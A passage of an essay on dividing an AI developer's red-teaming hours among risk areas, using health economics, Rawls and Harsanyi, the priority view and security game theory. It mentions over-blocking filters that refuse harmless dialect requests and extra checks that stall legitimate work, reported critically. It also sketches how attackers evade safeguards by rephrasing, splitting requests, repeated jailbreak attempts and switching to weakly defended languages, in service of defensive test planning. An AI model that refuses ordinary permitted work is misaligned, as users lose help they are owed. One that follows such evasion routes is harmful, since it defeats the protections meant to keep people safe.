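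A more mathematical approach asks how a decision changes the distribution of health across society. Asaria, Griffin and Cookson, in *Distributional Cost-Effectiveness Analysis*, set out two stages and apply them to bowel cancer screening in England. The analyst first models how much health each social group would have under each option, then scores the whole distribution for both total health and unfair inequality. A common way to score it is the Atkinson formula:

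equivalent health = [average of h^(1−ε)]^(1/(1−ε))

Here h is each person's lifetime health and ε measures how much we dislike inequality. When ε is 0, the result is the plain average, and as ε rises, the result approaches the health of the worst-off. The formula needs a slightly different form when ε is exactly 1. Suppose half the population can expect 60 healthy years and the other half 72, for an average of 66. With ε at 5.36, the equivalent is about 64.6, so we would give up 1.4 years of average health to close the gap.

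That value of ε, the median from a Dutch survey of June 2025 reported in the *Equity-Adjusted Net Health Benefit Tool*, implies that a gain to the worse-off counts 2.6 times as much as the same gain to the better-off. The researchers surveyed 1,101 adults but kept only the 472 who passed checks for understanding the graphs and answering consistently. The result therefore comes from the people who coped best with a difficult questionnaire, though the researchers reweighted them to match the population by age, sex and education.

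### The disability complaint

In 1992 the federal government refused to approve Oregon's revised plan, saying it discriminated against disabled people, and asked the state to remove the factors it objected to. The same objection applies to QALYs in general. If a disability lowers someone's quality of life to 0.6, a treatment that extends her life by 20 years gains 12 QALYs. The same treatment gains 20 for someone without the disability. A service that funds the cheapest QALYs will therefore prefer to save the second person. Many disabled people also rate their own lives higher than the general public does, so a score based on the public's ratings may be too low.

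Severity weights don't fix this. Both patients are about to lose nearly all their remaining health, so both get the weight of 1.7, and the scores become 20.4 and 34. Counting past losses, as the earlier Norwegian committee proposed, helps people disabled since birth. Another remedy is to value every added year of life in full, whatever the patient's disability. A treatment that both extends life and improves the added years then gets no credit for the improvement, but that is a smaller fault than ranking people's lives.

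A developer that used DALYs to estimate severity would introduce the same bias. The suicide of a teenager with a serious chronic illness would count for less than that of a healthy classmate. The developer can avoid this with almost no loss of accuracy by assigning the same value to every death at a given age and using disability weights only to compare injuries that people survive.

### The weights in the example

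To apply a severity weight, the developer multiplies the harm in an area by w before dividing the hours. The formula becomes

h = (1/k) × ln(wkH/m)

where H is the starting harm, k the rate at which testing works and m the weighted marginal return that all funded areas share. The table applies the same weight to teenagers in crisis and speakers of the small language, and leaves the other two areas at 1. The last column counts harm without any weights.

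| Weight on B and C | A | B | C | D | Total harm left |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 (no weight) | 380 | 241 | 0 | 380 | 230 |
| 1.2 | 367 | 265 | 0 | 367 | 231 |
| 1.7 | 336 | 303 | 26 | 336 | 237 |
| 2.6 | 293 | 346 | 68 | 293 | 256 |

At 1.7, total harm is only 7 units above the minimum. Teenagers' harm falls from 60 units to 44 and the small language's from 50 to 44, while health questions and cyberattacks each rise from 60 to 75. The total rises so little because the last hour in each area prevented nearly the same amount of harm under the unweighted split, so moving the first few hours adds very little harm. Each further hour moved adds more. The formula would give the equal split of 250 hours each if harm to teenagers counted double and harm to speakers of the small language counted eight times as much. That split leaves 301 units of harm.

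Neither group clearly qualifies for the 1.7 weight under NICE's test. A teenager who dies loses all her future health, which easily passes the threshold, but NICE averages over everyone with the condition, and most teenagers in crisis survive. Speakers of the small language may not be ill. They face a higher risk than other users because the model serves them worse, which resembles a health inequality more than a severe disease. NICE handles inequality separately, and its committees can relax the price limit when there is good evidence of a substantial effect.

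England's funding policy for very rare diseases may be a closer parallel for a small language. NICE explains that the NHS can pay £100,000 or more per QALY for these diseases because it is hard to develop medicines and gather evidence for so few patients. That is about four times the lower end of the standard range. With a weight of 4 on area C and 1.7 on area B, the small language would get 154 hours, compared with 26 if its weight were 1.7, and total harm would be 263 units. Because the weight changes the allocation so much, a developer should publish the weight it used and, as NICE does, the result without it.

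### Where the comparison with health breaks down

NICE can usually draw on clinical trials of a treatment's effects, but no one has run a trial of what an extra hundred hours of red teaming does for teenagers. A developer's evidence also goes out of date faster, since a new model may replace the tested one within months. NICE's committees may accept more uncertainty for rare diseases, for treatments used mainly by children, and where barriers to care or research have kept a disadvantaged group out of the data. A developer could likewise accept a rougher estimate for a language with few speakers, rather than give it no red-teaming hours because data are lacking.

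The duty to rescue also applies differently to red-teaming. A patient who needs an appendectomy is a known person under a doctor's care, whereas testing before release prevents injuries to people nobody can yet identify. Developers feel that duty later, when a family sues.

The largest difference concerns area D, because attackers can look for the areas that a developer has neglected. Most diseases don't change in response to how a health service divides its budget, although bacteria do evolve resistance to antibiotics. Moving from no weights to a weight of 1.7 takes 44 hours from testing for cyberattacks, which adds 15 units of harm according to the formula. That figure assumes that attackers won't change their behaviour, and it will be too low if they notice the weaker defence.

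## Should the population at greatest risk come first?

Minimising expected harm gives the speakers of the small language (area C) no hours, and a severity weight of 1.7 gives them only 26. A developer who finds this unfair could judge each split by the person it leaves worst off. This rule, called maximin, picks the option under which the worst-off person does best. In red-teaming, the worst-off person is the one at greatest risk, so the developer looks for the split that makes the highest personal risk as low as possible.

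Maximin ranks two options equally if the worst-off person is equally badly off in both. Leximin, a refinement, breaks the tie by comparing the second-worst-off, then the third, and so on until the options differ. *Rawlsian Contractualism and Healthcare Allocation* (Gibson, 2021) gives an example with three people, whose happiness is either 6, 6 and 2 or 55, 5 and 2. The worst-off person has 2 either way, but the second-worst-off has 6 in the first case and 5 in the second. Leximin therefore ranks the first higher, although total happiness is 48 units greater in the second.

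### Risk per person in the example

Personal risk is expected harm without the number of people:

risk per person = exposure × failure rate × severity

Leaving out that one number reverses the order of the areas. The small language ranks last by total harm but first by harm per million people, at 500 units, compared with 200 for teenagers in crisis (B), 4 for health questions (A) and 2 for cyberattacks (D). If all the harm were deaths, counted at 10 units each, one in 20,000 speakers of the small language would die each year, compared with one in 2.5 million adults with health questions.

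Under maximin, the first 183 hours go to area C, which brings the speakers' risk down to the teenagers' 200 per million. The two areas then share the other 817 hours equally, since testing reduces risk at the same rate in both.

| Test area | Hours under maximin | Harm left per year | Risk per million people | Risk per million when total harm is lowest |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A. Everyday health questions | 0 | 400 | 4 | 0.6 |
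| B. Teenagers in crisis | 408 | 26 | 26 | 60 |
| C. Speakers of a small language | 592 | 3 | 26 | 500 |
| D. Help with cyberattacks | 0 | 400 | 2 | 0.3 |
| Total | 1,000 | 829 | | |

The greatest personal risk falls from 500 per million to 26, but total harm stays at about 829 units when it could be 230. No hours would go to health questions unless the budget exceeded about 1,748 hours.

### Why Rawls put the worst-off first

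The American philosopher John Rawls made the best-known case for this kind of priority in *A Theory of Justice* (1971). He imagined people choosing the principles of their society from an "original position", in which nobody knows their own wealth, talents or social position. Rawls compared following maximin to choosing as if an enemy were going to assign your place in that society, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Original Position*.

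Rawls thought such caution rational when three conditions hold:

- The people choosing have little or no basis for estimating probabilities.
- The cautious option guarantees a minimum they can live with, and they care little about getting more.
- The other options could leave them with something they could not accept.

He later played down the condition about probabilities. It also mattered to him that the choice is final and settles everyone's prospects for life. His argument from what he called the strains of commitment is that people should agree only to principles they could still willingly accept if they turned out to be the losers, and few could accept poor prospects for themselves so that better-off people might have even more.

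Rawls applied his principles to the "basic structure" of society, meaning its major institutions, and wrote that maximin is not in general a suitable guide to choices under uncertainty. In *Some Reasons for the Maximin Criterion* (1974), he distinguished maximin as a standard of fair distribution from maximin as a rule for uncertain choices, and defended the standard without relying on the rule. Gibson argues that Rawls's principle of distribution is about reciprocity, the fair terms on which people share what they produce together. On this reading, it can't be turned into a formula for allocating health care case by case.

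A red-teaming budget meets Rawls's conditions for putting the worst-off first poorly, because the developer has rough probabilities for most areas and can change the split when the next model arrives. His argument from the strains of commitment, that people shouldn't agree to terms they couldn't accept living under, applies better. A speaker of the small language could fairly ask why she should accept a risk more than 800 times that of an adult with health questions. Giving her priority would lower her risk by 474 units per million and raise that adult's by only about 3.4.

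### Harsanyi's objection

The economist John Harsanyi argued in *Can the Maximin Principle Serve as a Basis for Morality* (1975) that maximin gives absurd results. In one example, you live in New York and must choose between a dull, badly paid job there and an excellent one in Chicago, which you could reach in time only by flying. The worst outcome of choosing Chicago is death in a plane crash, so maximin requires you to stay in New York, however small the chance of a crash. Harsanyi thought maximin was no better as a moral rule. If there is only enough antibiotic for one of two patients with pneumonia, maximin requires giving it to the one who is also dying of cancer and would gain a few months, rather than to the one who would recover completely.

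Harsanyi was most disturbed that maximin would always put the worst-off person's interests first, even if that person gained almost nothing and everyone else lost a great deal. In the example, the last 100 hours that maximin gives to areas B and C lower the greatest risk from 33 to 26 per million and prevent about 8 units of harm. The same 100 hours would prevent about 177 units if split equally between health questions and cyberattacks.

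Harsanyi kept the idea of choosing without knowing one's position, but had people assume an equal chance of being anyone. They would then choose whatever gave the best average result. The earlier argument for minimising expected harm has the same form. The woman in it didn't know which of 301.1 million people she would be, and her chance of speaking the small language was about one in 3,000. Harsanyi objects that maximin makes her behave as if she were almost certain to be among the worst-off.

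Rawls replied that maximin is "a macro not a micro principle", unsuited to a doctor's choice between two patients. Harsanyi answered that a whole country faces the same choice when it decides which kinds of patient to treat, and asked how many people it takes for morality to change. His answer is good if "macro" means many people, but weaker if Rawls meant the institutions that set the terms of people's lives. On that second reading, Rawls's theory doesn't directly support using maximin for a company's testing budget, though it might apply better to a law that set testing duties for every developer.

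Another reply is that maximin can be wrong in most cases and right in a few. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes someone who needs a small sum to stay alive and must choose between getting exactly that sum for certain and gambling on much more. Refusing the gamble is sensible even if its average payout is far higher. Moehler (2018), in *The Rawls-Harsanyi dispute*, argues that Rawls and Harsanyi disagreed about moral ideals, not decision theory. Harsanyi's use of equal chances expresses impersonality, while Rawls's refusal to use probabilities expresses autonomy, reciprocity and impartiality. If Moehler is right, no proof about rational choice can settle how a developer should divide its red-teaming hours.

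Harsanyi did accept maximin as an approximation for some practical purposes, such as setting income tax, because it needs less detailed comparison of how much people gain. He thought the two rules would usually lead to much the same choices. In the example, however, maximin leaves 3.6 times the minimum total harm, so a developer can't defend it here as an approximation.

### When testing barely helps the worst-off

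Harsanyi's objection is strongest when the worst-off are also hard to help. Suppose testing is 500 times slower in the small language than elsewhere. Spending all 1,000 hours there would lower the speakers' risk only from 500 per million to 495 and prevent half a unit of harm a year. Maximin still requires the developer to spend every hour on them, because any other split would leave them at slightly greater risk.

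If testing achieved nothing in area C, every split would leave its speakers at 500 per million. All splits would then be equally good under maximin, while leximin would be decided by the next group, with 891 hours going to teenagers and 109 to health questions. So how the whole budget is split depends on whether an hour of testing in area C has a tiny effect or none, a difference no team could measure.

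When testing in a language is ineffective, the developer may help its speakers more by other means, such as translating risky questions into a language that its safeguards handle well. Ineffective testing is not worthwhile even if each speaker faces a high risk, though that risk is a reason to look for something that works.

### The priority view

*Equality and Priority* (Parfit, 1997) describes a position between the two rules, called the priority view. On this view, benefiting people matters more the worse off they are, but a large enough benefit to better-off people can outweigh a smaller one to the worse-off. Suppose half of a population is at 100 and the other half at 200, and we could instead bring everyone to 145. The total would fall, but someone who holds the priority view could prefer the change because gains to the worse-off half count for more.

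The priority view differs from a belief in equality. Parfit compares the worse-off to people at high altitude, who find it hard to breathe because of where they are, not because others live lower down. A developer that wanted only equal risk could move closer to it by making its model worse for adults. That would help nobody, and on the priority view it would not be good in any way.

One way to put the view into numbers is to minimise

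N × r^p, summed over all areas

where N is the number of people in an area, r is the risk per person that remains, and p sets how strongly the worse-off count. When p is 1, this is the ordinary sum of expected harm. As p grows, the best split approaches maximin. The second column of the table compares preventing a unit of harm for people at 500 per million with preventing one for people at 4 per million.

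| p | How much more a unit counts at 500 than at 4 per million | A | B | C | D | Total harm left | Greatest risk per million |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 (expected harm) | Equal | 380 | 241 | 0 | 380 | 230 | 500 |
| 1.2 | 2.6 times | 298 | 313 | 113 | 275 | 261 | 284 |
| 1.5 | 11 times | 208 | 377 | 253 | 162 | 364 | 141 |
| 2 | 125 times | 118 | 440 | 393 | 49 | 564 | 70 |
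| Maximin | No limit | 0 | 408 | 592 | 0 | 829 | 26 |

Raising p from 1 to 1.2 lowers the greatest risk by 216 per million and adds 31 units of total harm. Going from 2 to maximin lowers it by only another 44 per million and adds 265 units of harm. A mild priority for the worst-off therefore achieves most of the reduction in the greatest risk that their defenders could want, while adding only a small part of the harm. The extra weight shrinks as the group's risk falls, unlike the fixed severity weights that health agencies use.

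The priority view doesn't determine which p the developer should choose, and Parfit accepts that there may be no precise answer. The view also concerns how well off people are overall, so a developer that measures only the risk from its own product is applying it to a small part of people's lives. A speaker of the small language, for example, may be richer and healthier than an adult who asks about chest pain.

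### Who counts as a group?

Maximin's allocation depends heavily on how the developer defines its groups. Area B contains only teenagers in crisis. If the developer had instead counted all teenagers who use its product, say 50 million, the same 200 units of harm would come to 4 per million. Maximin would then give the area about 11 hours instead of 408, even though the teenagers in crisis would be in just as much danger.

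Splitting a group can also change how the hours are allocated. Suppose 200,000 of the 100 million adults in area A take a drug with dangerous interactions, and they bear 160 of the area's 400 units. Their risk is 800 units per million people, the highest of any group. If the developer tests for them separately, maximin gives them 457 hours, speakers of the small language 363 and teenagers 180. The split takes 228 hours from the teenagers under maximin, but only 24 under the rule of minimising expected harm.

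Populations could be split further, down to a single person. If one user had an expected harm of 0.01 units a year, the rate would be 10,000 units per million people, and maximin would spend 794 of the 1,000 hours on that user. Rawls avoided this by comparing representative members of broad classes, and Shenoy and Martin state leximin in the same terms. Some machine-learning methods instead set a minimum group size. *AI Fairness Beyond Complete Demographics* (2025), a survey, describes one that protects every group above a certain size, even when the developer doesn't know who belongs to which. The survey also notes that a model may do badly for people who belong to two groups at once, such as women of a particular nationality.

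Broad groups can conceal large differences. Brito, Rios and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Is Not Universal*, tested 14 language models with 43,961 prompts designed to draw out hateful content about 16 minority groups. The rate at which a single model resisted varied by as much as 42 per cent depending on which minority the prompt attacked. One score for "identity hate" would have hidden this. (The groups here are the targets of the abuse, who need not use the model at all.)

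A developer can reasonably stop dividing users into smaller groups when a group is too small for the developer to measure its failure rate or design a separate test for it. The developer should also define the groups before calculating how many red-teaming hours each one gets, because anyone who can redraw the groups afterwards can shift hundreds of hours between them.

Even with the groups settled, someone could object that the worst-off are the people who end up injured, not those at greatest risk beforehand. An adult who dies after bad health advice is no better off than a teenager who dies. If deaths are the worst outcome and no split of the budget prevents all of them, every split ties under maximin. Under leximin, the best split is then the one with the fewest deaths, whichever group they fall in. For the gravest harms, this comes close to minimising total harm.

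### Training models for the worst-off group

Machine learning has its own version of maximin, though researchers apply it to training a model and not to dividing testers' hours. Ordinary training minimises the average error over all examples, so a group that supplies one example in a hundred has little influence. In 2019, Sagawa and colleagues studied a method for neural networks called group distributionally robust optimisation, which instead minimises

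the largest of L₁, L₂, …, Lₙ

where each L is the average error for one group. Work on "minimax group fairness" pursued the same aim. *AI Fairness Beyond Complete Demographics* reports mixed results on whether helping the worst group also narrows the gaps between groups.

Researchers have since applied the idea to language models, which companies commonly train on people's preferences between answers. MaxMin-RLHF learns a separate model of each group's preferences, then trains the language model to serve the least satisfied group as well as possible. *SharedRep-RLHF* (2025) questions whether this still protects a minority that supplies very little data, and proposes using all the groups' data to learn some of what they have in common. A developer would face the same difficulty with a language that has 100,000 speakers.

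Directly targeting the lowest group's score may not be the best way to raise it. *APPA* (2026) tested ways of combining the preferences of people in different countries. With its adaptive method, the worst group's alignment score on one task rose from between 0.66 and 0.72 before training to between 0.81 and 0.84 after. A variant based on the minimum score treated groups fairly evenly, but its worst group consistently scored lower than the worst group under the adaptive method. These scores measure agreement with people's opinions, so they are only indirect evidence about safety.

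*Not Safe for All* (2026) provides a closer test, using filters that block harmful requests to image generators. With training data that was 99.5 per cent standard English, a filter was right 84.58 per cent of the time for the worst-served group. Showing it the groups in equal proportions during training raised this to 90.79 per cent. Adding a penalty for errors on the worst group raised it only to 91.50 per cent, and that further gain could be due to chance. A fully balanced dataset removed the gap between groups, but the paper considers such data practically infeasible to collect for marginalised dialects. In this experiment, better use of the data helped the worst-served group far more than the maximin rule did.

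Nearly all of that gap came from the filter blocking harmless requests in dialect, which a red team that counted only harmful outputs would miss. Yoon, Park and Ritter (2026), in *Who Pays More for Safety*, found a similar problem when they compared language models with and without safety training. The models with safety training consistently lost more usefulness for non-English users than for English users. In several languages, users also had weaker protection. The models seemed to become more useful in some other languages, but only because the safeguards failed to engage. A developer that puts these users first should therefore check how much usefulness they lose from its fixes, as well as what harm the fixes prevent.

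Some repairs help several groups at once. *Multilingual Safety Alignment via Self-Distillation* (2026) trained models in four languages and tested them in ten. Safety improved in languages outside the training set with no reported loss of general ability, but protection in Swahili and Javanese was still inadequate in some cases. *Multilingual Safety Alignment Via Sparse Weight Editing* (2026) made a small change to a model's weights without using translated test prompts, and harmful answers fell most in languages with little training text.

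With such carry-over, giving priority to the worst-off would mean sacrificing much less overall. The example's figure of 829 units is based on the assumption that work on one area does nothing for the others. If each hour on teenagers or the small language also did as much for health questions and for cyberattacks as a tenth of an hour spent on each, maximin would leave about 514 units, and the greatest personal risk would still be 26 per million.

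## How should testing respond to attackers who choose the weakest point?

For cyberattacks (area D), the developer faces real enemies, unlike the imaginary one in Rawls's comparison, and they look for the requests that its safeguards handle worst. If the developer blocks one route, attackers can switch to another, which security researchers call displacement. For example, after airports installed metal detectors, some terrorists switched from hijacking planes to kidnapping people.

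Every split so far is based on the assumption that an hour of testing in area D lowers the harm there, whatever the developer leaves untested. This is reasonable for health questions, because people asking about chest pain don't pick a language for its weak safeguards. It may be badly wrong for attackers, who can choose the weakest point.

### Why the chance of an attack is not a fixed number

The US Department of Homeland Security has ranked possible terrorist targets with a formula much like the one for expected harm:

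risk = threat × vulnerability × consequence

Cox (2008), in *Some Limitations of "Risk = Threat × Vulnerability × Consequence"*, objects that the formula leaves out correlations between threat (the probability that someone attacks), vulnerability (the probability that the attack succeeds), and consequence (the damage if it does). Suppose a safeguard is down on half of all days and attackers try on half of all days. Multiplying the two probabilities predicts a successful attack on a quarter of days. But attackers who check first, and attack only when the safeguard is down, will succeed on half of all days.

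Cox also argues that such scores can't show how best to divide defensive resources, because a score describes the risk under the present defences and attackers will respond to the new ones. He recommends that the defender predict the attacker's best response to each possible defence, then pick the defence that does best against the response it would provoke.

Brown and Cox (2011), in *How Probabilistic Risk Assessment Can Mislead Terrorism Risk Analysts*, show that an estimate of which attack is most likely can change which attack the attacker chooses. Suppose experts rank five attacks from most to least likely, and the attacker learns the ranking. He may avoid the top two because the defender will be ready for them, and the bottom two because they probably won't work. He then chooses the third, which makes the ranking wrong. Another attacker, with no idea what will work, may copy the experts'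 first choice, which makes the ranking right even if the experts drew it up at random.

Keeping the estimates secret doesn't solve the problem, because the attacker may learn something the defender doesn't know. In another of their examples, attack A has a 30 per cent chance of success and attack B has 60 per cent. Either would kill a million people if it succeeded. The defender can cut the death toll to 100,000 for one of the attacks, or to 200,000 for each of them. Suppose the attacker can find out beforehand whether B will work, and switches to A if it won't. Defending only against B, the attack more likely to succeed, then saves 540,000 lives on average, while defending against both saves 576,000.

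Records of past attacks can mislead too, as these invented figures from Brown and Cox show.

| Successful attacks | Attack A | Attack B |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Skilled attackers | 500 of 1,000 (50%) | 10 of 11 (91%) |
| Unskilled attackers | 5 of 100 (5%) | 100 of 1,000 (10%) |
| All attackers | 505 of 1,100 (46%) | 110 of 1,011 (11%) |

B works about twice as often as A for both kinds of attacker. It looks safe in the last row only because the unskilled attackers mostly choose it, so a defender who saw only that row would concentrate on A. If better defences against A pushed everyone towards B, each group's success rate would roughly double. A developer could make the same mistake with its own logs. If mainly amateurs try to get round the safeguards in a small language, their low success rate is weak evidence of what an expert could do there.

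### Committing first

Game theorists call this situation a Stackelberg game. A leader commits to a plan, and a follower sees it and chooses the reply that suits them best. The developer is the leader, since its safeguards are in place before attackers start trying the model.

Suppose an airport has two terminals and one patrol. An attack would do 8 units of harm at the large terminal and 2 at the small one, but any attack on a guarded terminal fails. If the patrol guards the large terminal with probability p, an attack there does 8(1 − p) units of harm on average, and an attack on the small terminal does 2p.

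| Chance that the patrol guards the large terminal | Expected harm from attacking the large terminal | Expected harm from attacking the small terminal | Harm if the attacker picks the worse |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 100% | 0 | 2 | 2 |
| 50% | 4 | 1 | 4 |
| 80% | 1.6 | 1.6 | 1.6 |

Tossing a coin each morning to decide which terminal to guard is worse than always guarding the large one. The best plan is to guard the large terminal with probability p, where 8(1 − p) = 2p. This gives p = 0.8, at which the attacker's expected gain is the same at either terminal.

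The patrol has to move at random because it can't be in two places at once, but testing hours can be divided, which makes the problem simpler. Powell (2009), in *Sequential, nonzero-sum "Blotto"*, studies a defender who must divide resources among several sites before an attacker strikes. The defender's best plan is a fixed division, not a randomized one, that makes the attacker's best available payoff as low as possible, even if the attacker's gains differ from the defender's losses. This resembles maximin, applied to routes of attack instead of people.

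### Patrols at Los Angeles airport

In August 2007, police at Los Angeles International Airport began using a Stackelberg game to place vehicle checkpoints on the roads into the airport. They had previously run one checkpoint a day in a fixed sequence, which anyone watching could have learned. *Deployed ARMOR Protection* (Pita, Jain and colleagues, 2008) describes the program that replaced the sequence. The program takes estimates of what different kinds of attacker would gain, and what the airport would lose, on each road. It then calculates how often to guard each combination of roads and draws the day's schedule at random with those probabilities. With two checkpoints and three roads, one of which leads to little of value, it might guard the two important roads 70 per cent of the time and each of the other two pairs 15 per cent. From November 2007 the program also assigned dog teams to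 terminals.

In simulations, three dog teams on the weighted schedule protected the airport better than six teams sent to terminals with equal probability. But the simulated attackers knew the probabilities and chose perfectly, as the program assumes. *A Framework for Evaluating Deployed Security Systems* (Taylor, Kiekintveld and colleagues, 2010) reports experiments in which people earned money by raiding treasure guarded by pirates. The program's schedules did better than equal probabilities in every condition, whether the players could observe the defence perfectly or not at all.

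The evidence from the airport is much weaker. Pita, Bellamane and colleagues (2009), in *Security Applications*, write that police reported more arrests for offences such as drug violations and carrying concealed firearms. These arrests don't show that the patrols prevented a terrorist attack, and nobody can count the attacks they deterred. The airport had also increased its security budget and begun to run several checkpoints at once, which would probably have raised arrests under any schedule. A proper experiment would have required turning the program off on some days, which might have made passengers less safe. So models and laboratory experiments provide good evidence that weighting the probabilities beats treating all targets alike, but there is almost no evidence about real attackers.

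### The cyberattack hours in the example

Minimising expected harm gave area D 380 hours. Suppose the developer spends them all on a common language such as English, but attackers can get the same help by writing in the small language of area C. Testing cuts the harm possible through English to 60 units a year, but the attackers switch languages and all 400 units remain. If the developer instead spends 190 hours on each language, about 155 units remain (400 × e^(−0.95)) whichever one the attackers choose.

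Because the developer has two languages to defend, each hour spent on area D achieves half as much as before, and the harm left after h hours is 400 × e^(−0.0025h). The developer can then redivide the whole budget by repeating the earlier calculation with this curve.

| Test area | Hours, ignoring switching | Harm left if attackers switch | Hours, allowing for switching | Harm left |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
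| A. Everyday health questions | 380 | 60 | 354 | 68 |
| B. Teenagers in crisis | 241 | 60 | 215 | 68 |
| C. Speakers of a small language | 0 | 50 | 0 | 50 |
| D. Help with cyberattacks | 380, all in the common language | 400 | 431, half in each language | 136 |
| Total | 1,000 (rounded) | 570 | 1,000 | 323 |

Nearly all of the improvement comes from dividing the cyberattack hours between the languages, which reduces the total from 570 units to about 325. Moving another 51 hours into area D reduces it by only about 2 more units.

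Testers now spend about 215 hours in the small language, which got none when the developer considered only the harm to its speakers. They spend those hours on requests for help with cyberattacks, so the work doesn't directly protect speakers who ask about medicine. Those speakers benefit if the reviewers, translations or filters also help with other risks. If each of the 215 hours did a tenth as much for area C as an hour spent there, the harm to speakers would fall from 50 units to about 45.

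An even split is right only if the two routes are equally useful to attackers. Suppose attackers who wrote in the small language got worse help and could do at most 200 units of harm. The first 139 hours would then go to the common language, to reduce the possible harm there to 200 units as well, and the two languages would split the rest evenly. Of 380 hours, the common language would get 259 and the small one 121, and attackers could still do 109 units of harm by either route.

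Attackers can also choose among many more than two languages. If ten are equally useful to them, testing in area D works a tenth as fast. The earlier table on slower testing shows that area D then gets 133 hours, and 487 units of harm remain overall. With twenty languages, area D gets no hours. A developer in that position needs a safeguard that covers every language at once, perhaps by translating each request into English before filtering it. Even if an hour of work on that safeguard achieved only a fifth as much as an hour of testing in one language, it would be the better choice once attackers had more than five languages to choose from. *Defending against Terrorist Attacks with Limited Resources* (Powell, 2007) includes the same option for governments, which can guard individual sites or spend on borders and intelligence to protect all of them.

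### What attackers pursue

AI companies publish reports on the misuse they detect. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) covers operations the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. These involved cyberattacks, influence campaigns, surveillance, scams, biological misuse, conventional weapons and distillation, which means training one model on another's answers. Those responsible included suspected state agencies, criminals and spyware sellers. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026) lists romance scams and other frauds alongside covert influence campaigns. Anthropic had also described a romance-scam bot in August 2025. A developer that tested only for catastrophic misuse would miss these frauds.

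The reports are a better guide to what attackers try than to how often they try it. Anthropic says it chose the most notable and novel cases, not typical ones. *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats* (Guru, Moix and Klein, 2026) gives better evidence of frequency. It covers 832 accounts that Anthropic banned for malicious cyber activity in the year to March 2026. About two-thirds were used to seek help developing malware, while only 6.5 per cent were used to move between machines inside a network the attacker had already entered. The share of accounts that Anthropic rated as medium risk or higher rose from 33 per cent in the first half of the year to 56 per cent in the second. Better detection may explain some of the rise, and the sample excludes anyone Anthropic did not catch.

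The risk score behind those ratings adds components including the attacker's profile, the model's contribution and the impact. Guru and colleagues chose addition because multiplying would give a score of zero whenever one component was missing, even for someone who built working malware but had no known victim. Addition makes sense for deciding which accounts to investigate. But as they acknowledge, the score doesn't predict whether an attack will succeed, so a developer can't use it alone to divide testing hours.

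There is clear evidence that attackers switch between tools. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025) found that a growing number appeared to use several AI models, and described a probable Russian influence operation that had returned after an earlier ban. Anthropic reports that some attackers rephrased their requests or broke them up after a refusal, at times successfully. Language is not much of an obstacle to them. One operator who didn't speak Arabic used Claude to approach people in Syrian dialect, and a French advertising agency ran fake news sites in about 20 languages. These cases show that these attackers could work in a small language, but not that they would pick one for its weak safeguards, because they were choosing whom to deceive.

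Anthropic also argues that AI makes attacks cheap enough to be worthwhile against targets that attackers used to ignore. Speakers of a small language may once have been safe from most foreign scammers, who wouldn't have paid a translator to reach 100,000 people. The developer in the example should therefore consider adding tests for fraud against those speakers.

A high average refusal rate gives limited protection against people who keep trying. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) reports that the company's new model refused 91.5 per cent of requests in a set of cyber jailbreak tests, up from 59 per cent for an earlier model. If each technique had an independent 8.5 per cent chance of working, someone who tried ten would get through at least once 59 per cent of the time. OpenAI reruns jailbreaks it has already found as well as looking for new ones, which is sensible because attackers will return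 to any old route that reopens.

Attackers may also move to another company's model. Suppose half the harm the developer blocks in area D happens anyway, with a competitor's help. Each hour of testing there then prevents half as much harm, and the best split gives the area 289 hours instead of 431. A developer concerned only with its own liability would ignore this, because it wouldn't be blamed for a competitor's failures. But if every developer cut its hours for this reason, attackers would have an easier time everywhere, which is a good argument for common testing standards.

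### Attackers who do not look for the weakest point

Few attackers compare every route. Many will give up after a refusal or stay with the language they know. The next table shows the split of area D's 380 hours for different shares of attackers who switch languages. Each share is the portion of the 400 units those attackers account for. In the table, the others use only the common language.

| Share of harm from attackers who switch | Hours on the common language | Hours on the small language | Harm left | Harm left if all hours go to the common language |
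| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0% | 380 | 0 | 60 | 60 |
| 10% | 380 | 0 | 94 | 94 |
| 25% | 300 | 80 | 134 | 145 |
| 50% | 190 | 190 | 155 | 230 |
| 100% | 190 | 190 | 155 | 400 |

Testing the small language becomes worthwhile once switchers account for about 13 per cent of the harm, and an even split is best from 50 per cent upwards. Nobody knows the true share. Splitting the hours evenly when nobody switches leaves 95 more units of harm than necessary, while testing only the common language when everybody switches leaves 245 more. A developer should therefore put some hours into the small language unless it has good reason to think that switching is rare.

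The share should depend on harm, not on the number of attackers. A hundred teenagers who give up after one refusal may do less harm than one criminal group that tries everything. The airport experiments suggest that a defence designed for perfect attackers works reasonably well against imperfect ones. However, Taylor and colleagues found that schedules built around the mistakes people make did better against some players.

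### Users who are not attackers

A teenager in crisis isn't looking for the developer's weakest point. He may rephrase a question after a refusal, and tests for area B should allow for that, but he won't switch to another language because its filters are worse. For areas A, B and C, the ordinary estimate of exposure and failure rate is still the right starting point. Powell's 2007 framework treats strategic and non-strategic threats together, such as when a health service must prepare for both bioterrorism and natural outbreaks.

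A developer that forgot the difference might plan as if an attacker would strike whichever area had the most harm left. It would then divide the hours to make the largest remaining harm as small as possible. Cyberattacks would get 569 hours, health questions 285 and teenagers 146. Each of these areas would be left with 96 units of harm, and the total would be 339 instead of 323. The harm to teenagers would rise from 68 units to 96, even though no such attacker exists in their case.

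Security work can also crowd out testing for unintended harms, because a successful jailbreak makes a better demonstration than a slightly wrong answer about insulin. As with Fable 5, the safeguards can get in the way of harmless users. OpenAI expected Astra's extra checks to slow or stop some legitimate work, including some that doesn't look related to cybersecurity.

### Publishing or hiding the test plan

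If attackers respond to what they know, a developer has some reason to keep its testing plan secret. *Allocating Defensive Resources with Private Information about Vulnerability* (Powell, 2007) models a defender who knows which sites are weak and an attacker who doesn't. Spending more on a weak site reduces the damage from an attack there, but it may reveal that the site is weak. In the model, secrecy generally matters more than reducing this damage when weak sites are no easier to improve than strong ones, so the defender divides its resources as if it didn't know which sites were weak. If weak sites are easier to improve, spending more on them can be worth the risk.

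Red-teaming will often fall into the second case, because testers tend to find the most weaknesses in their first hours on a neglected area. A developer that tests before release can also fix a weakness before outsiders learn how it divided its testing time.

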